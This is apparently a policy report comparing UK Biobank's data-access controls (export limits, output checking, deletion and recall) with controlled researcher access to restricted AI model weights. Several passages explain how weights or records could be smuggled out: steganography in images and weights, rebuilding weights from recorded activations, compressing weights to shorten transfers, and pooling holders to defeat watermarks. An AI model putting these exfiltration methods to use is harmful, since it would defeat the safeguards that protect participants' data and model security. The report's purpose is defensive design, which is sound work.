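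The closure also delayed future work. UK Biobank stopped accepting new applications, and its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) put the next data release in the first half of 2027.

Murray had told Parliament that UK Biobank would suspend downloads in the short term. The charity instead suspended all access, although the first stage of its reopening plan was to allow analysis without downloads. If it had been able to switch off exports separately in April, many researchers might have kept working while it investigated. The public bodies might still have insisted on a full closure, but the charity could have offered them an alternative. A developer should build and test a separate switch for exports before it lets anyone use the weights.

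### What a platform costs its users

The closure locked out more than 20,000 researchers. Some told UK Biobank that they might miss thesis deadlines, conference submissions or milestones in funded projects. If every researcher locked out lost one week of work, the total would exceed 400 working years.

About 1,200 projects from before the 2024 change were still running in April with their own downloaded copies of the data, and presumably many of them could carry on. The closure therefore did the most damage to researchers who had moved to the platform as UK Biobank wanted, and some of them may try harder to keep a copy next time.

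Users must also pay for storage and computing on the platform, even if their university already owns suitable computers. During the closure, UK Biobank waived charges for storage after 22 April and for jobs that the shutdown had interrupted, according to Collins's *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*. In normal times, a group that runs out of money can lose its work. DNAnexus, the American company that runs the platform, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it may delete inactive or unfunded projects.

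UK Biobank depends on DNAnexus as well. Their six-year contract was due to expire in June 2026, during the closure. UK Biobank decided to extend it and to look for a new platform in the second half of 2027, after choosing a cloud company to store the data. Changing providers would mean moving an enormous dataset and helping thousands of researchers adapt their programs. UK Biobank also had to get activity logs from DNAnexus to investigate the April listings.

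A developer that hosts its own weights doesn't need an outside provider, but researchers then depend on the company they are studying. The company could withdraw a model halfway through a project, perhaps just to free up computers for a newer one. Before researchers start, the developer should promise to keep a particular version available for a fixed period and to give notice before withdrawing it.

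### NIH's cloud repositories and the UK guidance

NIH has also moved much of its genomic data to cloud platforms, though it still allows downloads. *Inverting the model of genomics data sharing with the NHGRI AnVIL* (Schatz, Philippakis and colleagues, 2022) describes one of these platforms, which is run for NIH's genome institute and stores the data next to computers that researchers can rent. Data access committees still decide who may use controlled data, but an approved researcher can open a dataset on AnVIL without copying it to a university.

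Cloud companies usually charge for moving data out. At 10 cents per gigabyte, downloading 100 terabytes of genomes would cost $10,000, which is a good reason to analyse them on the platform. But a table of health records might cost only a few cents to download, so the charge does almost nothing to protect the small files that are easiest to misuse. NIH's 2025 security rules may have more effect, because a university that can't afford to bring its own servers up to the new standard has a reason to work on a platform that meets it.

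In the UK, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) explains how organisations should give approved users access to such data. The guidance came out in July and focuses on the Five Safes, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). The framework alone can't determine whether downloads are acceptable, since UK Biobank also used it to describe its download system. The answer will depend largely on whether officials accept a contract as a safe setting.

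### What researchers need from a model

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for people who test models. At the lowest level, testers can only send prompts and read the answers. At the highest, they can also examine the model's internal workings and get detailed information from the developer. More access reduces the chance of missing a dangerous capability but creates security problems. The levels do not specify where the model file is kept, and a platform could offer all three.

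| Research | What it needs | What a hosted service can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Many answers from one fixed version, sometimes with the safety filters off; the model's written reasoning; the probability it gives each possible next word | All of this, if the developer grants the permissions |
| Interpretability | Intermediate values, the ability to change them during a run, gradients, and sometimes the weights themselves | Most of this, by running the researcher's code next to the model; reading many weights directly would amount to copying the file |
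| Fine-tuning | Training on the researcher's own examples, a choice of training methods, saved versions to test | Standard methods, with the altered model staying on the server; unusual methods need more freedom to run code |

A gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's output. The full gradient contains one number per weight, so it can be as large as the model, and researchers would normally have to analyse it on the server.

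Services of this sort already exist for models whose weights are public. NDIF, a US research project based at Northeastern University, keeps large models loaded on shared computers. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain in *NNsight and NDIF*, a researcher writes a short program that specifies which intermediate values to read or change, and the service runs it inside the model and returns the values the researcher asked to save. This lets a small university group study a model too large for its own computers.

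Fine-tuning can work in a similar way. In October 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a service that lets researchers control training from their own computers while it runs on the company's servers. Tinker trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves, and the user can download it. The developer of a restricted model might also allow adapter downloads, since an adapter is useless without the original weights. The developer should be more careful if those weights have already leaked, because an adapter that restores a hacking skill would then be useful to an attacker.

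NDIF and Tinker show that remote research on a model's internals is practical, but not that it's secure. Their users could download the same models elsewhere, so they had little reason to attack the service to get them. An organization hosting secret weights would have to assume that some users' programs might try to steal the weights. It would need to run each program in an isolated environment without internet access, which would rule out some tools researchers like to use.

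Evaluators have also tested closed models without receiving the weights. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from testing each other's models through the companies' ordinary online interfaces, with some external safeguards relaxed. Two large companies can negotiate such an arrangement more easily than an academic group, particularly if the group's findings might be unflattering.

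A hosted service could therefore support most evaluations and much interpretability and fine-tuning research. It is less suited to inventing new training methods or redesigning part of the model, though many researchers doing that work could use an open model instead. The best reason to send out a copy is that researchers checking a developer's safety claims may not want the developer to see every experiment or control the machine that produces the results. A government institute or university could host the weights for these researchers, as long as it could protect the weights as well as the developer would.

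### A limit on outgoing data

A model's size makes it easier to guard on a platform. If each parameter takes two bytes, 70 billion parameters take

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

If the platform limited all outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need 140 days to copy a 140-gigabyte file of model weights. Renaming or encrypting the file wouldn't help, because it would still be about as large. A model with a trillion parameters would take more than five years. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary controls of this kind for the systems that hold its weights.

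The same limit would do very little to protect health records. A table with 50 facts about each of 500,000 people, at four bytes per fact, takes up 100 megabytes, a tenth of one day's allowance. A genetic study's results can easily be larger, since 10 million DNA variants at 50 bytes each take up 500 megabytes. The size limit UK Biobank planned in April could therefore have blocked an honest researcher's results while letting the participants' records through, so the charity was right to settle on inspecting files.

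For weights, the limit on outgoing data has to apply to all users combined. If each user could send out 1 gigabyte a day, 20 accomplices, or a thief with 20 stolen accounts, could copy the model in a week. If 100 researchers shared a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, each could still send out 10 megabytes, which is plenty for tables, graphs and short reports.

The shared daily allowance is too small for raw intermediate values. A model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer passes on 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, so the allowance would cover roughly 760 tokens a day. Interpretability researchers would have to store and analyse these values on the platform, and the developer would have to give them enough space and computing power.

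The 140 days are also an upper estimate. A thief could shrink the file to 35 gigabytes, and the transfer to 35 days, by storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte instead of two. This usually reduces a model's performance only slightly. The developer would still have time to notice, but only if somebody watches the traffic and investigates when an account sends out its full allowance every day.

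A limit at the network connection doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, or stop an administrator from raising the limit. The developer should therefore encrypt its storage and require two people to approve any change to the limit.

The limit also doesn't protect against people who want to use the model's abilities and don't need the file. One gigabyte can hold about 170 million words of the model's answers, which somebody could use to train another model. Working attack code for a piece of software may take up only a few kilobytes, so a user could write it on the platform and export it in a file smaller than a graph.

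## Checking what leaves a secure platform

Many secure research platforms also have someone inspect each file before it leaves, because a limit on the amount of outgoing data doesn't stop leaks that fit in a small file. Statisticians call this output checking. They developed it mainly to catch mistakes by honest researchers, who can publish a table without noticing that it reveals something about a person.

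### How a harmless table can identify someone

The simplest problem is a small count. If a table of a village's residents shows one vet with epilepsy, anyone who reads it and knows the vet learns the diagnosis. A larger count can be just as revealing when everyone in a group shares the same trait. If a table shows that all 14 teachers at a school take antidepressants, it reveals this about each of them.

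Extreme values are another risk. Statistical software often prints the highest and lowest values by default, and neighbours could probably identify the person with the highest income in a small county. An isolated point at the edge of a graph can also identify someone. In business data, even a total can reveal one firm's figures. If one of six firms makes 95% of an industry's sales, the total is a good estimate of that firm's sales.

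Differencing, or subtracting one table from another, is harder to spot because each table looks fine by itself. If one researcher publishes figures for villagers aged 50 to 59 and another publishes figures for those aged 50 to 58, subtracting the second table from the first leaves the figures for those aged 59.

| | Aged 50 to 59 | Aged 50 to 58 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 63 | 1 |
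| Taking antidepressants | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Average income | £31,000 | £30,500 | |

The village has one 59-year-old, who takes antidepressants. The averages also reveal that person's income:

64 × £31,000 − 63 × £30,500 = £62,500

The smallest count in the two original tables is 11, so a rule against small counts would not have blocked either one. Rounding works better. If both researchers rounded their counts to the nearest five, both tables would show 65 people, 10 of them taking antidepressants, and subtracting one from the other would reveal nothing. The income calculation would fail too, because it needs the exact counts.

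UK Biobank guards against a similar problem with location data. It can tell a project either the one-kilometre square or the small census area a participant lives in, but not both, because a square and a census area may each contain hundreds of people but have only one house where they overlap.

The charity also tells researchers how to protect participants in published results. They should round small counts to a base of at least five, and calculate totals from the rounded figures so that nobody can work out the exact counts. Websites that let visitors browse results need at least 100 participants in each cell. The higher number makes sense because visitors can compare many more combinations than a printed table contains. But researchers apply these rules themselves, and when the sale listings appeared in April 2026, nobody at UK Biobank was checking files before they left its platform.

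### From request to release

On a platform that does check, the procedure usually goes something like this:

1. The researcher asks for certain files to be released and explains what each one shows, including how many people are behind each figure.
2. A trained checker looks for small counts, extreme values and overlaps with earlier releases.
3. A second checker goes through the same files independently.
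4. If both are satisfied, staff release the files. Otherwise they return them with a reason, such as an age group that is too small, and the researcher can fix the problem and ask again.

OpenSAFELY has two independent checkers review every release, according to the Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*. Researchers must also take a course that covers disclosure risks, so they should catch some mistakes before the checkers see them.

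Checking delays research most on a validation server, where the researcher can't see any result until it has passed. The Census Bureau's server takes at least seven business days. On a secure platform, she can look at 50 graphs in an afternoon and request the release of only the two she wants to publish.

Checkers can follow fixed rules or use their judgement. A rule such as "no count below ten" is quick to apply, and two checkers will nearly always reach the same decision. But it would block a table showing that three hospitals closed last year, which anyone could learn from a newspaper, and it would allow the two village tables. In principles-based checking, the threshold is only a starting point. The researcher can argue for an exception, and the checker can refuse a table that meets the threshold if it could still reveal confidential information.

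Judgement leads to better decisions than rules when the checkers are well trained and the researchers explain their work honestly, but it costs more and is harder to automate. A large platform will probably need to apply rules to most files and have people review the difficult ones.

### The gap at UK Biobank

UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* prohibited researchers from downloading any individual-level data, including variables they had generated on the platform, and allowed only summary results. However, the technical block covered the files that UK Biobank had supplied but not new files made from them, so researchers could download altered participant records as results.

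Closing this gap requires a person or a program to check what each file contains. The charity couldn't have simply blocked every file made from participants' data, because that would have blocked all results.

UK Biobank had known for at least a year that it needed such a check. It had consultants draft a specification in spring 2025, and agreed that year with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until a check was in place. Hospital diagnoses remained available there without one. It is hard to see why hospital records needed so much less protection, even though they are less complete than a family doctor's.

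DNAnexus, which runs the platform, looked for suspicious activity such as unusual downloads only after it had happened. In December, UK Biobank (2025) announced that it would buy an output checking service before seeking new cloud storage or a new platform. It was still evaluating bids when the data appeared for sale.

Manual checks could have started sooner, but UK Biobank estimates that they would need more than 80 full-time staff. In its invitation to bidders, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), the charity calls manual checking "neither desirable nor feasible" and mentions 5,000 publications in the past year. If 80 people each worked 220 days a year, they could spend about three and a half days on every publication. That seems longer than checking a few tables would take, so the estimate presumably includes many files that are never published.

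As a simpler temporary measure, a program could have searched outgoing files for the identifiers that mark each project's data and sent any matches to a person for review. One screenshot from the sale listings still showed such identifiers. A careful thief would have deleted them, but the check might still have caught a careless one.

### UK Biobank's planned automatic check

The oversight committee's report gives two dates for the automatic system that will replace most manual checking. The date in the main text is early 2027, but the detailed timetable has the developers finishing between April and June. Researchers with spring deadlines should probably plan for the later date.

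According to the invitation to bidders, the system will have two parts. The first examines the file and scores how much it might disclose. The second gives the researcher a score for credibility, based on their record with UK Biobank. A file then gets a rating:

- Green files pass.
- Red files fail.
- Amber files are unclear, and the researcher's score determines how people review them.

UK Biobank chose a supplier on 22 May 2026 and published details of the contract in August. It had estimated the contract's value at £2 million. In its invitation to suppliers, it asked for "transparent, heuristic rules" for examining files, whereas the oversight committee describes the system as "AI-enabled". The difference matters to researchers because someone can explain which rule a file broke, but it may be hard to explain why a machine-learning model flagged it.

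The credibility score is the weakest part of the plan. UK Biobank's experience supports Green and Ritchie's view that no model can estimate the chance of a user selling data. At least two of the sellers in April reportedly used a colleague's account, so the system would have scored the colleague. A low score could also mean extra delay for a new researcher who has done nothing wrong.

A program that checks only the finished file may also lack the information it needs. A table of average incomes might not include counts, so the program can't determine whether an average covers 2,000 people or two. It also can't detect differencing without a record of what other researchers have already released.

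The oversight committee writes that, once a manual or automatic check is in place, what happened in April "should no longer be possible". That is reasonable for a plain table with a row for each participant, but too confident if someone disguises the data. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million brightness values. Changing the last binary digit of each makes no visible difference, but it can store three million yes-or-no facts, or six for every participant. The platform could prevent this trick by compressing images again before release, but a thief could hide data elsewhere.

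The planned upload controls would make it harder to bring in a program that disguises data, but a competent programmer could still write one on the platform in a few minutes.

Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, calls the system "the world's first automated checking system" able to do this, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank takes steps after data listed for sale in China*. If he is right, nobody yet knows how well such a system works at this scale. UK Biobank should have outsiders try to get disguised data past it, and publish how often they succeed and how many legitimate results the system delays. This would also answer the complaint in medConfidential's *Annex 4* that nobody independent had assessed the platform.

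### Checking during the analysis

SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) is a set of free British tools. The researcher makes tables and regressions with SACRO's versions of the usual commands. The software checks each result while it still has access to the underlying records, so it can detect when an average covers only two people. It can hide the risky figures, or the researcher can ask for an exception and explain why. A human checker then reviews the results alongside the software's warnings and decides whether to release them.

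This is a better design for honest researchers, who find out about a problem while they can still fix it easily. It also saves the checkers from reconstructing how somebody made a table. But a dishonest researcher can avoid SACRO's commands, so a platform would still have to inspect any file made without them. The tools are also much less useful when the output is a complicated model instead of a table.

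### Trained models as outputs

A researcher who trains a model on UK Biobank data to predict who will develop heart disease may want to take the model to a hospital. Nobody can read the numbers in the model file as a table, but they may still contain information about individual participants.

Some types of model store training records directly. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by finding the most similar people in its training data, so the model file has to include their records. Some support vector machines, another common method, keep a selection of the training records. A checker who knows which method was used can refuse these files without further tests.

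Other models leak less obviously. A model often assigns a higher probability to the correct answer for people it was trained on. If it gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 99% for people in the training data and around 85% for similar people outside it, an attacker who already has someone's record can guess whether that person took part. This is a membership inference attack. If the study only included people with one disease, membership may itself reveal a diagnosis, as with the pooled DNA results that NIH once withdrew.

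An attacker may also infer missing facts. If he knows everything about a participant except whether she smokes, he can try both answers and see which makes the model more confident. He may be able to recover whole training records from generative models, which produce new text, images or DNA sequences. UK Biobank's oversight committee sees a "reasonable prospect" of this and wants research on it as part of a wider review of re-identification.

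GRAIMATTER, a British project that reported in 2022, worked out how platforms should handle requests to export models. Its recommendations include planning for the export at the start of the research, training the model with software that warns about risky settings, and simulating attacks on the finished model before releasing it. The platform needs some records that the researcher didn't use in training to run the simulation, which is a good reason to mention the export early. GRAIMATTER also recommended legal agreements to cover what happens to a model after release.

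Checkers can use simulated attacks to measure privacy risk, but an average result can mislead them. Suppose an attack is used to predict whether each of 1,000 people was in the training data. Random guessing would be right for about 500 of them. If the attack is right for 510, the model looks almost safe, but the attack may be reliably right about 20 people with rare diseases and no better than chance for everyone else. Checkers should therefore look at the attack's most confident predictions.

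Simulations also assume that the researcher isn't hiding anything. A researcher could hide 10 megabytes of other data in a model with 10 million four-byte weights by overwriting the last byte of each weight, and the model's predictions would hardly change. That is enough space for 20 bytes about each UK Biobank participant. Rounding the weights before release would remove the hidden data.

In a March 2025 notice, NIH warned researchers that a generative model trained on controlled-access genomic data might reveal some of the data, and it restricted the sharing of such models. The restriction is cautious and will prevent some useful models from reaching other scientists. But NIH sends data to thousands of institutions and has no single platform where it could test every model, so a general restriction is easier to apply than GRAIMATTER's approach.

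### What researchers could make from restricted weights

When the restricted material is itself a model, researchers will produce other things that may carry part of it away.

| Derived artifact | What it could carry away | Could a checker recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | The whole model, slightly changed | Yes, by its size and by comparing it with the original |
| Adapter | A change in the model's behaviour | Yes, but its effect becomes clear only when someone runs it |
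| Recorded activations | How the model processed particular inputs and, in bulk, some of its weights | Usually, by format and size |
| Large set of answers | Examples for training an imitation | Not reliably |

A fine-tuned copy is the easiest to catch. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a program that compares the file with the original will show that they are nearly identical. A thief could defeat that comparison by reordering the weights, but the developer can also refuse to release any file that large, since graphs and tables don't need to be that size.

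Adapters are much smaller than the models they modify. One block of weights in a large model might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67 million weights. A common kind of adapter stores the changes to that block as two strips of 8,192 by 16, or about 262,000 numbers, 0.4% as many. A checker can recognise these shapes but can't tell from them whether the adapter makes the model better at French or at breaking into computers. To find out, someone has to attach it to the model and test it, and a short test may miss a skill that appears only after a particular phrase. An adapter needs the original weights to work, so the check can be brief unless those weights have leaked.

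Interpretability researchers record activations, the intermediate values in a model's computation. With enough of them, an attacker could work out the weights. A block of weights turns one list of numbers into another by multiplication and addition, so each recorded pair of input and output lists gives the attacker a set of equations. For a block with 8,192 columns, about 8,192 suitable pairs are enough to solve for every weight.

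At two bytes per number, the recorded pairs would take up 268 megabytes, twice the 134 megabytes of the block itself. An attacker who chose the inputs could leave them out of the file, but the outputs alone would be as large as the block. A limit on total outgoing data therefore works about as well against activations as against the weights.

Large sets of model answers are the hardest outputs to check. A researcher who tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests might ask 10,000 questions and get 300 words in reply to each, which comes to three million words, or roughly 18 megabytes of text. The researcher could reasonably want these answers for a paper, but somebody could also use them to train another model to answer in the same way, and the checker couldn't tell from the file which use was intended.

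The developer could let researchers store all the answers on the platform and release only the scores and a small sample. Other scientists could ask to inspect the full set there. The results would be harder to verify than if all the answers were released, but much easier than if nothing were.

### Why the statistical rules don't work for dangerous knowledge

UK Biobank's thresholds of five and 100 refer to the number of people whose data a figure is based on. Working attack code and instructions for making a virus more infectious aren't based on people's data, so a checker who applied the statistical rules to them would find nothing wrong. Rounding doesn't help, but leaving out detail sometimes does. For example, a paper can report that a model broke into six of ten test systems without explaining how.

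Checkers would need to judge whether a file would help someone do serious damage that they couldn't do otherwise. They could test this by giving the same task to the best openly available model. If that model's answer is just as good, withholding the restricted model's answer protects nobody. If it isn't, a specialist has to judge how much the restricted model's answer would help an attacker. Two specialists may well disagree, and they can't settle it with a count, such as the number of people behind a figure in a statistical table.

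Differencing has a rough parallel here too. A researcher could export an attack in five pieces over five weeks, with each piece looking like ordinary code. Checkers would have to review a project's earlier exports as well as the new one, so their work would grow with every release.

As with applications, the company has a motive to block research that might embarrass it. One of the two checkers should therefore come from outside the company, and both should have a deadline.

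Staffing depends mostly on how many files a person has to check. If 100 researchers each sent two files a week, and two checkers each spent half an hour on every file, the work would take 200 hours a week, or five to six full-time jobs. Few people can judge attack code or virology, so the developer should let software release small tables of scores and have specialists check only text, code and adapters.

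## Ending access and deleting copies

A custodian that keeps its material on a platform can end a project by closing the accounts. If it has sent out copies, it has to ask every holder to delete them and then decide whether to believe their replies.

### Closing a project

NIH grants access for a year at a time. Before the year is up, the lead researcher must renew the project or close it, and in both cases report how the team used the data. NIH's 2025 agreement requires an institution that closes a project to destroy every copy and version of the data, and any data it derived from them. This includes data in cloud storage and on virtual machines as well as on the institution's own servers. The researcher then confirms the destruction in dbGaP's online system.

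An exception for reproducibility lets the institution keep encrypted copies of the minimum data it needs to comply with the law, its own retention policy or a journal's rules, or to support published results. It may use them to check those results, but not to answer a new question, even one that the original approval covered.

The exception is sensible because other scientists may challenge a paper years later. But the agreement sets no date for destroying these copies, and the duty to send annual reports ends with the project. A university could therefore still have the data long after everyone who used them has left. Encryption protects the copies if someone steals the disk, but the university has the key and can still read them.

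UK Biobank's contracts normally last three years. Its *Closing your project* explains the online form that the researcher fills in at the end. The form lists places where the data might be, such as servers, devices and cloud storage. The researcher answers yes or no for each and picks a deletion method from a menu. For Windows servers, the options include Cipher, a tool that overwrites the free space on a disk but doesn't affect copies that haven't been deleted. Overwriting is useful because deleting a file usually leaves its contents in place until the computer writes something else there.

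Some universities run their own checks before anyone signs a deletion certificate. At the University of Sheffield, a member of staff asks the project team whether any other copies exist, including altered ones. The IT department then deletes the project's folder. If the folder still contains files, the department returns the request instead, in case it is the wrong folder. The job ticket supports the certificate and is good evidence that the folder was deleted, but the university relies on the team's memory for any other copies.

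Backups can make a certificate of deletion wrong even if the signer was honest. If a university backs up its servers every night and keeps each backup for 90 days, a file that a researcher deletes today will survive in the backups for another three months.

### Unconfirmed deletions at UK Biobank

UK Biobank's oversight committee gave these approximate figures in June 2026:

| Group | Number | When they must delete |
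|---|---|---|
| Institutions allowed to download data before August 2024 | 1,500 | When each project ends |
| Institutions that had not confirmed deletion after their agreements ended | 700 | Already overdue |
| Institutions with exemptions from the 2024 ban on downloads | 200 | Typically the end of 2026 |
| Older projects with downloads that were still running in April | 1,200 | April 2027 at the latest |

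The groups overlap, and the last row counts projects rather than institutions. The April 2027 deadline may have changed, because UK Biobank later extended all projects by six months to make up for the closure of its platform. If the extension covers downloaded data, some holders could keep their copies until October 2027.

medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* concludes from these figures that about half of UK Biobank's customers never confirm deletion. That may overstate the problem. UK Biobank supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects, or nearly three per institution. If researchers failed to confirm deletion for one project in five, and each institution had three completed projects, the share of institutions with at least one confirmation missing would be

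1 − 0.8³ = 49%

Even with 700 of the 1,500 institutions in default, researchers could have confirmed deletion for most projects. But some of the 1,500 may have had only current projects, with nothing to confirm yet, and excluding them would raise the share in default.

Without a confirmation of deletion, UK Biobank can't tell whether a researcher still has the data. A professor may have wiped the server and retired without filling in the form, or may still have a copy on a laptop. UK Biobank had let hundreds of these cases build up. The three-year limit evidently had little effect on its own, even though project leads received reminders.

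### The recall

On 28 April, science minister Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that UK Biobank was contacting all the institutions again about downloaded data (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). In its June report, the committee recommended removing downloaded datasets from researchers' computers as far as possible, with incentives to move projects to the platform and audits of the riskier cases. *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (Moran, 2026) described this as an attempt to recall data from legitimate researchers.

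The main incentive to confirm deletion applies to the whole institution. UK Biobank's *What must I have done before I can access the UKB-RAP?* bars everyone at an institution from returning to the platform until the charity has confirmation of deletion for all of that institution's completed projects. The charity won't consider new applications or extensions from the institution either. If a university has 20 completed projects and one retired professor hasn't replied, every researcher there who uses UK Biobank has a reason to track that professor down.

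This should work well at universities that still want the data. It gives no leverage over institutions that have lost interest in UK Biobank, which are probably where old copies have been forgotten. Access also depends on a signed confirmation rather than on the deletion itself, so a department that can't trace its old copies can unlock the platform for all its colleagues by signing anyway.

UK Biobank has therefore commissioned outside inspections. According to a contract notice on D3 Tenders, a website about public contracts, the inspectors will contact institutions, collect evidence of whether they have deleted the data, and report back. UK Biobank planned to appoint two independent organisations without a competition, which should save time. But its 2022 contract may not let them inspect an institution that is not under suspicion.

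SC Media reports Collins's encouraging statement that most researchers have complied with the deletion requirements, but gives no number. Several hundred institutions could still have failed to comply. UK Biobank should publish how many of the 700 institutions have confirmed deletion, how many the inspectors have checked, and how often the inspectors found data that an institution had said it had deleted. The last figure would be the most useful because it would show how far to trust the other confirmations.

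### The participant who withdrew

Sometimes a custodian has to recall data while a project is still running. In one of dbGaP's 38 recorded violations, an institution realised it had submitted data from a participant who had withdrawn from the study. By then, 49 approved users had downloaded the dataset. NIH removed the participant's data, posted a corrected version, and "requested, and confirmed" the destruction of all 49 users' copies and every analysis based on them.

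NIH doesn't explain how it confirmed this. It would have known whom to ask from its download records, an advantage over a custodian that doesn't know who has its data. It could then have relied on an email from each user, a signature from each university, or perhaps a record from the IT department. It probably accepted written statements. In another case, NIH confirmed that three people it had never approved had destroyed data they found on a sharing site, and it may not have had a contract with them.

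Most of the 49 users had no obvious reason to keep one participant's record, so the statements were probably sincere. But all of them had to find every copy. If each user had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all 49 succeeded would be

0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 8%

Even at 99% each, the chance would be only about 61%. Users would also have lost some work by destroying the analyses, which gave them a reason not to search too hard.

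Ending access is much easier when researchers use the data on a platform. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* explains that when someone withdraws, researchers lose access to the supplied files and database containing that person's data until they accept an update, so UK Biobank doesn't have to trust them to delete that material. However, the notice mentions only material that UK Biobank supplied, so a table that a researcher built from it might still contain the person's data.

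### Why nobody can prove deletion

On the day the government announced the sale listings, an MP asked how UK Biobank had reassured itself that no further copies existed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). UK Biobank couldn't have known this, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so examining the original can't show how many copies there are.

A holder can prove the narrower claim that a particular disk no longer contains the file. Suppose the disk holds one terabyte. The custodian sends the holder a terabyte of random data to store, which cannot be compressed and so fills the disk. The custodian then asks for the result of a short calculation that requires all of that data. If the correct answer comes back quickly, the disk has no room left for the old file.

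This test, called a proof of secure erasure, works only if the custodian knows the disk's true size and can be sure no other computer is helping it pass. Even then, it covers only that disk. To rule out other copies, the custodian would have to test every device the file could have reached, including memory sticks in people's homes. Signed confirmations and job tickets have the same limit, since they only cover places somebody thought of.

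### Inspection, marked copies and expiring keys

Inspectors are more likely to find leftover copies if the holder has logged every copy from the first day. If the logs show 12 copies and the holder can account for nine, the inspectors know to look for three more. This works only if the logs are complete and nobody has edited them. Weights are easier to search for than health records, because few files on a university's computers are 140 gigabytes. But the 35-gigabyte compressed version fits on a memory stick, which inspectors are unlikely to find.

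Marking each copy is meant to identify whoever leaks it, as UK Biobank's project identifiers do for health records. A developer could mark model weights by picking 1,000 of them at random and nudging each slightly up or down, in a different pattern for each holder. If a copy appears online, the developer compares it with the original to see whose pattern it matches.

The mark can survive a fair amount of damage. Suppose further training leaves only 600 of the 1,000 nudges pointing the right way. Another holder's pattern would match about 500 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 matches would be more than six standard deviations above chance. The developer could still be confident about where the copy came from.

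Several holders could do more damage together by comparing their files and scrambling every position where they differ. Two random patterns agree in about 500 places, which is enough to identify both holders. Five patterns agree in about 63 places, and ten agree in about two.

Marking also works only if the developer learns of the leaked copy and can obtain it. If a holder quietly keeps using the model after the expiry date, the developer has nothing to examine. The mark can't show whether the institution leaked the file or someone stole it.

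Expiring keys are the only one of these remedies that could stop someone from using an old copy. They would work roughly like this:

1. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, without the key.
2. A chip in the holder's computer sends a signed statement of which software it is running.
3. If the developer approves of that software, it sends the chip a key that works for a day.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read, and runs the model there.
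5. The chip erases the key at the end of the day and has to ask for another one.

When the project ends, the developer stops sending keys. Every encrypted copy, including forgotten backups, then becomes useless. This would mostly solve the problem of honest but disorganised holders failing to delete all their copies.

The method works only if the protected area is secure. In 2025, academic teams extracted secrets from such areas in Intel and AMD processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the computer's memory. This attack requires physical access, which the holder has. The approved software must also prevent users from exporting the weights, so researchers would face the same restrictions on programs and outputs as on a secure research platform. If the key or the decrypted file leaks even once, the weights can be used after the expiry date.

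### What an expiry date means for weights

A holder of weights doesn't have to keep the original file to keep the model.

| What the holder keeps | Could inspectors recognise it? | Would the mark survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The same file under another name | Yes, with a simple file comparison | Yes |
| A copy with a few weights changed | Yes, but only by comparing the weights themselves | Yes |
| A compressed copy | Probably, if they compress the original in the same way | Partly, since rounding removes many small nudges |
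| An average of the model and another version of it | Probably | Often, in weakened form |
| A new model trained on the original's answers | Not from its weights | No |

A deletion clause for model weights should cover altered copies and models trained on the original's outputs, as NIH's clause covers derived data. It should not include NIH's reproducibility exception, which lets researchers keep the minimum data needed to check a study. For a genetic study, that may be one table, but repeating an experiment on a model usually requires the whole model. Instead, the developer should archive the version used and let other scientists repeat the experiment on the developer's servers.

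An expiry date can still reduce accidental leaks. Suppose 100 institutions hold a model that will stay ahead of open models for six months, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. Without an expiry date, the developer should expect 0.5 leaks over the six months. If every institution deletes its copy after three months, the figure falls to 0.25. If 47% keep their copies, the same share as 700 of 1,500, it falls to about 0.37, a quarter below the original 0.5. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the institutions that ignore the deadline may also be the careless ones.

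The contract term would have to be short. With a three-year contract like UK Biobank's, open models would catch up two and a half years before anyone had to delete the weights. But a three-month term would leave little time for a research project, and renewing the contract for everyone who needs longer would remove most of the benefit of a short term.

An expiry date on an unencrypted file does very little to stop a holder who wants to keep the model. It makes keeping the file a breach of contract, which matters only if the developer finds out. Before sending such a file, the developer should consider whether it would let that institution keep the weights permanently. If not, a promise to delete them in three months isn't a good enough reason to send them.

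## Paying for controlled access

Someone has to pay the people who read applications, draft contracts, check files and track down old copies. Price lists and contract notices show roughly what this work costs.

Processing a request for controlled data is fairly cheap. TwinsUK, a British study of twins, charges academics £1,140 for a simple request for basic data and £1,620 for molecular data such as genetics. According to its *Data Access Costs*, these fees cover the cost of managing the application, the committee's review, and the work of the finance, legal and data transfer teams.

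Security is harder to price because the same precautions protect every project. CRISP, which links health records in Maryland, adds 15% to the bill to cover security and other operating costs. Under CRISP's *Fee Schedule* (2026), a basic extract costs $20,000, so a researcher outside the state pays another $3,000.

The biggest costs come from running a platform. Rough yearly figures for UK Biobank look like this:

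| Cost | Yearly amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Running the platform | £2.4 million | Half of a two-year contract for £4.8 million |
| Storing 30 petabytes | £5.4 million | An assumed 1.5p per gigabyte per month |
| Checking outputs by hand | £4 million | 80 staff at an assumed £50,000 each |
| Answering researchers' questions | £550,000 | 750 requests a week at an assumed half an hour each, with the same salary |

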